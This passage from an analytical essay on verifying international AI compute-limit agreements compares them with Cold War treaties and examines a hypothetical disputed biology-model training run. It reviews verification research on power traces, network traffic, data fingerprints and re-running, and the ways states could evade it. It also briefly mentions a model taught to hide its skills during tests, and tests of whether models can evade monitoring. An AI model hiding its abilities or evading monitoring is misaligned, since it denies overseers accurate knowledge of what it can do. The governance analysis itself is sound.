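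Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. The ABM negotiators also used a proxy, a radar's power and antenna area, which largely determine its range. That relation did not change between 1972 and 1985, whereas the relation between compute and capability changes every year as developers find better methods.

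The draft's commentary uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could after three years match one that used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by about a factor of seven. A cap alone would not stop AI from improving, as Finke also notes, so the draft restricts research into better methods as well and lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds for 30 days without waiting for the two governments.

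In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released unusually direct information about how much compute it takes to train leading models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that outsiders had assumed far more.

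*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals with firm limits on training compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁷ would have permitted most of Anthropic's 2026 models, since they used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. The limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, but if training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would make up that difference in a little over four years.

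The overestimates also matter because under a treaty a rival would be making the same kind of estimate. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that one line of Claude models took the compute of about 50,000 H100s. He halved the number of chips after Anthropic's disclosure. An error of that size could easily decide whether a rival accused a state of breaking a compute cap. It would not have mattered for the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was far over the power limit on anyone's figures.

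*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He supposed that Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods have cut the requirement to a third, so a rival would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. On his figures, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would still keep that level of ability well out of reach for now, while a cap of 10²⁷ would not.

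Pretraining loss also has problems as a proxy. It measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the reply by Anthropic's chief science officer that gave the company's figures, points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of ability, against 149 for o3, according to Faisal. A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. The test set-ups differed somewhat, so small gaps in score mean little, but this one is fairly large.

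The draft agreement avoids that gap because it counts reinforcement learning as training. It does not cover the computing a finished model does while answering a question, though Daley notes that letting a model reason for longer can add new abilities without a new training run.

Kaplan would instead use several measures, including tests of the finished model's abilities and of whether it can evade monitoring. These tests are closer to what people worry about, but they can't be run until the model is built, so an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing needs a rule that applies earlier. Tests of partly trained copies, which the draft allows, would help somewhat.

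The best argument for regulating compute is that large runs are hard to hide. Daley calls a large frontier run "a reasonably visible industrial event", because it takes chips, electricity and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. He adds that compute will not always be a good proxy. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, which draw some 10 megawatts. A site of that size would need about four months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, at the rate Scher and colleagues assume.

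A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same four months on only 100 chips, which fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. The argument that training runs are easy to see is therefore strong for the largest runs but weak for those near the draft's own limit. Scher and colleagues try to compensate by requiring every cluster of more than 16 H100s to sit in a declared, monitored building. Their low cap protects better against improved methods, but enforcing it depends much more on finding the chips.

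### Raising the limit and leaving

If the AI in question became safe, the parties would want to raise the cap. Finke surveyed earlier agreements, including the ABM Treaty and START, and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Finke recommends limiting AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A precise condition would be easier to check but might miss the real danger, and companies with money at stake would try to satisfy its wording.

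Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice rather than the six in the ABM and INF treaties. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Finke wants members to be free to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up, before its data centre is ready.

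The countries left behind, though, might get little more than four months' warning. The ABM negotiators relied on large radars taking years to build, so a state that withdrew would still have had most of the work ahead of it. A state leaving an AI agreement would already own its chips, and with 100,000 H100s it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the existing chips and the means of making them might delay this by a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, whereas Washington had insisted that the buildings at Krasnoyarsk be torn down.

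## Testing a state's account of a large training run

A hypothetical agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but exempts biological research. One state declares a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion fragments of data. It says the model is for designing proteins. A rival says it is a general-purpose model that could write software or plan a cyberattack as readily as design an enzyme. As under the ABM Treaty, each state judges for itself whether its project qualifies for the exception, and the other can only object.

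Both governments accept the size of the run, so the rival has to infer its purpose from evidence other than the number of operations. Power and traffic measurements are the easiest to obtain, but they are weak evidence of purpose. The code, the training data and the weights are much stronger evidence, but these are what the declaring state most wants to keep secret.

### Power and chip counts

The number of chips at a site puts a ceiling on what the site can have done. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would need

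1.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 300,000 seconds

for the declared run, or about three and a half days. In a month they could do more than eight such runs, so the rival would also want to know about the rest of the month. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. The site keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

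A power meter can help to check the register. The size of the load is not enough to identify a training site, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than the 10 megawatts such a site would need. But training also makes the power draw rise and fall about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate together and then use less power while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre's power draw and looked for this rhythm in five-minute stretches. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected it at least 96 per cent of the time, with a false alarm in 1 per cent of stretches without training. The best disguise they found, varying the amount of work between exchanges, hid the training in up to 73 per cent of stretches,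 but over a full day the method still detected 87 per cent of runs. In a small trial, the disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model. Other machinery with a similar cycle can set off the alarm, so a site could look suspicious even if its operator is honest.

The signal is clearer close to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They could distinguish training from inference (the use of a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, mainly because the current changes briefly when the chip updates the weights during training. But in a dispute over purpose, the state has already declared that it is training a model. The experiment did not test whether a probe could tell a biology model from a general one, because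 all 17 of its AI models were language models. If the two have the same design and size, the chips do much the same multiplications whether the numbers represent amino acids or English words.

A more promising approach is to record the declared work and look for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 GPU that was permitted only to run inference or idle. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in the inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. For the biology model, inspectors would have to record some genuine biology training and compare the rest of the run with it. Kimpson did not test whether the method can tell one training run from another.

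An alarm from this system shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may be permitted and may not even be training. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself establish a violation. Honest work would also set off some alarms. A simpler version of the system, fitted to a few minutes of inference, flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. A dishonest operator could also contaminate the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work, the system stopped detecting the hidden training that most resembled declared work, and nothing indicated a problem.

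Power measurements are also poor at ruling out a second job alongside the declared one. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia's older A100 chips and found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of a machine's full capacity without the total energy looking wrong. If the same share held for 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site could in theory hide another 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in three and a half days, as many as in the declared run. The share fell to about 6 per cent under the tightest conditions they considered, which let the verifier re-run the declared work.

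Electrical evidence therefore resembles the Krasnoyarsk radar's size and power, which did not settle what the radar was for.

### Network traffic

The chips in a large run constantly exchange data, and the pattern of the traffic shows how they share the work. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built to find faults on a commercial-scale training platform whose customers keep their settings private. The tool uses only records of each transfer's start time, duration and size, and which machines it connected. It identified the training jobs, and how each divided its model and data among the chips, with 100 per cent accuracy from one minute of these records.

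In the hypothetical dispute, such records would show whether the 10,000 chips were working on one model or several. They might also give a rough idea of the model's size, because the chips exchange corrections to the weights at the end of each step, and a larger model has more corrections to exchange. A state that declared 100 billion weights and trained 300 billion would therefore risk detection, but it could train a general model of the declared size without that risk. An honest run could also look odd if, for instance, engineers regrouped the chips after a breakdown or trained small trial models alongside the main one.

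Traffic may also give a hint of the model's type. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, used encrypted traffic to distinguish two simple kinds of neural network, with up to 100 per cent accuracy on a small test set. They suggest that an eavesdropper could work out the type of data as well. But they ran everything on one PC. One kind of network also always trained on images and the other on sunspot records, so the result does not separate the effect of the network's design from that of its data. Distinguishing a protein model from a chatbot would be a much harder test, because the two can share a design.

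The rival could not collect any of this from outside the site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a training run's distinctive traffic stays on the site's internal network.

### Code and training data

The closest counterpart in AI to the direction the radar faced is the model's training data. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot write software, much as the radar could not track a landing behind it.

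An inspector can begin by examining the code before the run starts. A protein model needs a vocabulary of a few dozen symbols, mostly for the 20 common amino acids, while a general language model usually has tens of thousands of word fragments or more. But a large vocabulary may have an innocent explanation, since biologists want to ask questions in English and much of what they know about proteins is in written papers.

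A small vocabulary may also disguise other kinds of data. DNA has four letters, so a string of four letters can take 4⁴ = 256 forms, one for each value of a byte, which computers usually use to store a character of English. An engineer could therefore rewrite any text or computer program as fake DNA. This would be inefficient, since 2 trillion letters would hold only 500 billion characters, but inspectors would have to look at the data to rule it out.

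In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) developed a way to certify which data went into a model. Their system records compact fingerprints of the weights and the data at every training step, and repeats some steps as a check. A verifier can then check whether a particular text was in the training data. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and at the largest size it lengthened training by at most 19 per cent.

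The rival could use this to ask about texts such as a programming textbook or the source code of a well-known operating system. But it would have to guess the texts in advance, and a textbook rewritten as DNA would have a different fingerprint. The practical version of the system also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's computers, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot tamper with. That assumption seems reasonable for research papers, which the system is meant for, but less so for a state with an intelligence service.

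The comparison with the radar is also limited, because the radar's bearing was fixed by its concrete structure, while a model's owner can give it a new vocabulary and train it further on other data. The original training data therefore show what the model can do now, but not what it might do next month.

### Re-running parts of the work

Records of code and data are useful only if the run really used them. To make this checkable, the state saves the weights at intervals and hands over a hash of each saved copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random, restart from the saved weights, repeat the calculation with the recorded data and compare the results. If a share *s* of the intervals is false and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

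1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Thirty checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a state that had faked the records for a tenth of the run. If the state had faked only a hundredth, the chance would be 26 per cent. That is less of a problem here, because secretly adding a handful of documents to a biology model's training data would not turn it into a good general-purpose model.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tried the method on very small networks of at most 500,000 weights. Some of their fake runs copied the statistics of honest ones. No statistical test distinguished these from honest runs, and only re-running caught them. The full system also rejected up to 4.4 per cent of honest runs, depending on the type of network. If that rate held for states, about one honest declaration in 23 would be wrongly rejected, which could start a diplomatic crisis.

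Honest work may fail partly because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders, so a repeated calculation rarely gives exactly the same weights. Inspectors have to allow some tolerance, which a cheat can try to exploit. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this problem for a model with 1.6 billion weights by making every machine add and round in the same fixed way. Anyone can now repeat a single step of that run on an ordinary computer and get identical digits. The researchers also published all the data and code, which the declaring state would be very unlikely to do. Their software slows training. *Verde* (2025) puts the slowdown at under 30 per cent for large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work.

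Re-running tests whether two things are the same, which is the kind of question the 9M729 dispute depended on. Inspectors use it to check whether the weights in a file came from the code and data in a declaration. It does not show that the declared data suit a biology model. A state would pass every check if it openly declared a mixture of biology and general data, or if it trained the declared biology model and also trained a general model somewhere else.

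### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished weights is like flight-testing a missile, because a success proves much more than a failure. If the supposed biology model writes a complicated computer program that works, the rival has shown that the model can program, but if it fails, the owner may have trained it to refuse or to do badly. Some general ability would also be consistent with the owner's account, since a model trained on a great many scientific papers will be able to discuss other subjects.

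According to Scher and Thiergart, a fair test requires that inspectors know they are testing the right model, that both sides can keep their secrets during the test, and that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Re-running and hashes help with the first requirement. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the science was too young to meet the third for many of the properties governments might want to verify.

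A stricter test could follow the INF Treaty, which defined a cruise missile's range as how far it could fly, not how far anyone had flown it. Inspectors could give a model a fixed amount of further training and then measure how well it writes software. A sensible amount would be 10²² FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unreported. This training would take about three days on 100 chips. A model that had learned only from proteins would probably still be poor at programming afterward, while a general model that its owner had taught to hide its skills might well recover them. The drawback is that the inspectors would need a working copy of the model, and the training would improve it.

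### Whether the run fits its declared aim

No single piece of this evidence is likely to settle the matter. One way to combine the evidence is to apply the test from the whaling case and ask whether the run's design and conduct are reasonable for the state's declared aim.

| | Fits protein design | Needs explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sequences, laboratory results, biology papers | Large amounts of software, news or conversation |
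| Design | Output in the form of sequences | Later training on long office or programming tasks |
| Scale | A size that follows from smaller trial models | A size that matches the leading general models |
| Tests during the run | Predictions for proteins left out of the data | Frequent scores for programming or negotiation |

The last row may be the most useful, because engineers test a model repeatedly while they train it and choose tests that measure what they care about.

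Suppose 60 per cent of the 2 trillion fragments are biological and the other 40 per cent are software and general web text. The biological part alone would take 60 per cent of the compute, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the cap. The state would need its exception only because of the other data, and the rival could fairly argue that the declared aim does not account for the run.

The state might reply that a model has to understand English before it can help a biologist. If the agreement copied the draft's ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP, the state might add that it could not have taught biology to an existing language model instead. This is a good reason to include some English, but not necessarily 800 billion fragments of general text and software. Judges who followed the whaling case would ask how the state had arrived at that number. They would want to see trial runs from before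 the dispute and evidence that someone had considered using less. They would also look at who used the model afterwards. If biologists had hardly used it after a year while military programmers used it every day, the state's explanation would look weak.

A state could still pass by finding a biological reason for each part of the data, and it might end up with a model that is also good at many other things. But it would have to leave out any data it could not justify, which should make the model less capable in general.

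Staff may know the purpose of a training run even when instruments cannot measure it. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six verification methods. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but their success would depend on how many people knew the truth and how loyal those people were.

### Proof and secrecy

An honest state could end most of the argument by letting its rival see everything, but that access could also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control to this problem. The problem is greatest when states cannot learn enough from outside and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on together.

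Daley's example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to check might also spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The two countries also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

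Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whom Daley also discusses, consider how easily outsiders can distinguish a weapon from civilian technology and how far the two share the same industry. Missile silos are distinctive and separate from civilian industry, so they are fairly easy to limit. Biological weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian biotechnology and share much of its industry, which helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley puts large AI clusters between the two, because the buildings are conspicuous but the same chips may serve companies, scientists and spies. A dispute over what kind of model the chips are training seems closer to the biotechnology case.

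The United States was lucky at Krasnoyarsk because satellites could photograph the best evidence of the radar's purpose, the direction it faced, without the Soviet Union having to reveal any more secrets. The comparable evidence for an AI training run is the training data, which is inside the data center and is among the most valuable things there.

Even routine measurements can reveal confidential information. The traffic records that Jiang and colleagues used exposed the settings that customers were trying to keep private. Daley adds that a series of routine reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, and that future AI systems may extract more from stored reports than anyone can today. Inspected states will therefore want to share less. This makes their compliance harder to confirm, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use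 the added doubt to demand stricter inspections. Daley thinks better monitoring technology can make this cycle worse.

His proposed remedy is what he calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and should not have to trust them to ignore the rest. Researchers have suggested several ways to do something of the kind:

- Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It gives the verifier only hashes of the traffic. If a question comes up later, the state has to produce matching data in a secure facility. They calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand. It is a design so far, and they expect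 that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.
- *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for companies that fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, for a client. The client picks some layers and steps, and the system repeats them inside a sealed part of a processor.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning and ties them to declared data. Liu and Sharma consider the technique usually too slow, and mention a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. The hypothetical model has 10,000 times as many.
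- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers proposals for a guard processor attached to each AI chip. It would count operations, record hashes of the training data and wipe its own secrets if someone opened it.

These tools could prove that a run used the data in a sealed file, but someone would still have to decide whether that data suits a biology model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides might one day trust the same AI system to carry out tests. The system could read the data in a sealed facility and report only the shares of biology and software. The governments would have to agree beforehand on an acceptable share, and would need a data centre that neither could tamper with, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

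A state may also refuse access. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a violation itself. Either approach is fair only if the access is limited enough for an honest state to accept. Otherwise a state protecting its best research would look the same as one hiding a forbidden model.

### Three and a half days

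The Krasnoyarsk radar would have taken about eight years to build, and the INF Treaty's commission first met to discuss the 9M729 three and a half years after the United States first complained about it. The hypothetical training run would take only three and a half days on 10,000 chips.

Instruments are fast enough for this, since Kimpson's system raised alarms within seconds, but governments are probably too slow. In the time available, the rival's officials would have to study the alarm, agree that it was serious, complain, receive a reply and decide whether to believe it. Daley warns that an agreement provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model. He wants monitoring during the run and a rapid procedure for challenges.

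An agreement could also make the exception conditional on a slower run. With 500 chips instead of 10,000, the run would take 69 days, which would give inspectors time to examine the data, repeat some of the steps and test partly trained copies. An honest biology project would lose two months, which would be inconvenient but not ruinous. The condition would be useless unless inspectors also knew what the other 9,500 chips were doing.

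Settling the question before the run begins would be better still. Some of the proposals in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would prevent a large run from starting until every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. The chips themselves would then enforce a veto like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. The rival would have to judge the run from its plans alone, without a power trace, saved weights or a finished model. But the plans include the code and the data, which are better evidence of purpose.

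### Pausing, custody and deletion

If the dispute starts after the run does, the mildest remedy is a pause. This does little harm to an honest state, because engineers save the weights regularly and can resume from the last copy. As a lasting solution, a pause has the flaw that Washington saw in a halt to construction at Krasnoyarsk: the state could later finish the work. A run that stops at 80 per cent is 17 hours from completion. The problem is also worse than it was with the radar, because an unfinished radar detects nothing, while a model at that stage already works and its owner can copy it. A pause is therefore useful only if inspectors also take control of the saved weights.

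Under supervised custody, the weights stay at a guarded site and biologists send their questions there. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to monitor how people use a model. But the weights are easy to carry off, since 100 billion of them at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second could send them out in 27 minutes. If the site's only connection ran at a thousandth of that speed, sending them would take more than 18 days, but the connection could still carry many written answers. Scher and Thiergart propose similar limits to stop separate groups of chips from training a model together. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed would also help, since it is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work.

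Custody of the model is much like the Soviet offer to turn the radar over to international scientists. Both keep something useful in use, and both fail if the owner changes its mind. A state that expelled the inspectors would have the model at once. With 10,000 chips, it could then train the model for a different purpose with another 10²³ FLOP in about seven hours.

Deleting a model's weights is much harder to confirm than demolishing a radar. A satellite could show that the buildings at Krasnoyarsk were gone, but inspectors who watch technicians erase a file cannot know that no other copy exists unless they have guarded every copy since the run began. Even complete deletion would achieve little. It would meet Washington's standard for the radar, since the state would have to start again from scratch, but the state could retrain the model in three and a half days.

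Washington could insist on demolition because the radar building had taken years of work. In AI, it is the chips and the data centre that take long to replace, and destroying them over one disputed model would be grossly disproportionate. The rival would have to rely more on penalties that affect later runs. Daley suggests stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets, and an agreement could also withdraw the offender's right to exceptions. An honest state has an option that Moscow lacked, which is to delete the disputed model and train it again with inspectors present, using about 830,000 chip-hours. This would show whether the declared code and data produce a biology model, though it would not prove that the state had kept no copy of the first one.
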